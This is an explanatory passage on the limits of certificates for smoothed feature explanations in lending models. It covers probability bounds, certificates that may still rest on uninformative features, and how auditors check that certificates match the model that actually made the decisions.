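A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed explanation. If a lender certifies that explanation but takes the reasons in its letters from ordinary SHAP, those reasons have no guarantee. The certificate also holds only with a stated probability. At 95% confidence, a lender that certifies 1,000 explanations could have up to 50 wrong certificates on average.

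An auditor who lacks the clean input can still compute a certificate from the stored record. It gives the number of top features that must also be in the clean input's smoothed list if the attacker's change was no larger than the certified radius.

The certified features may still be the wrong ones, as with the stable but uninformative grid patterns in Anani and colleagues' experiment. An auditor therefore also needs to test whether the model depends on the listed features, for example by removing them.

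A certificate also applies to only one set of model weights, so a lender that retrains its model has to compute the certificates again. An auditor has to check that the certificates belong to the model that made the decisions, because a lender could certify one model and use another.
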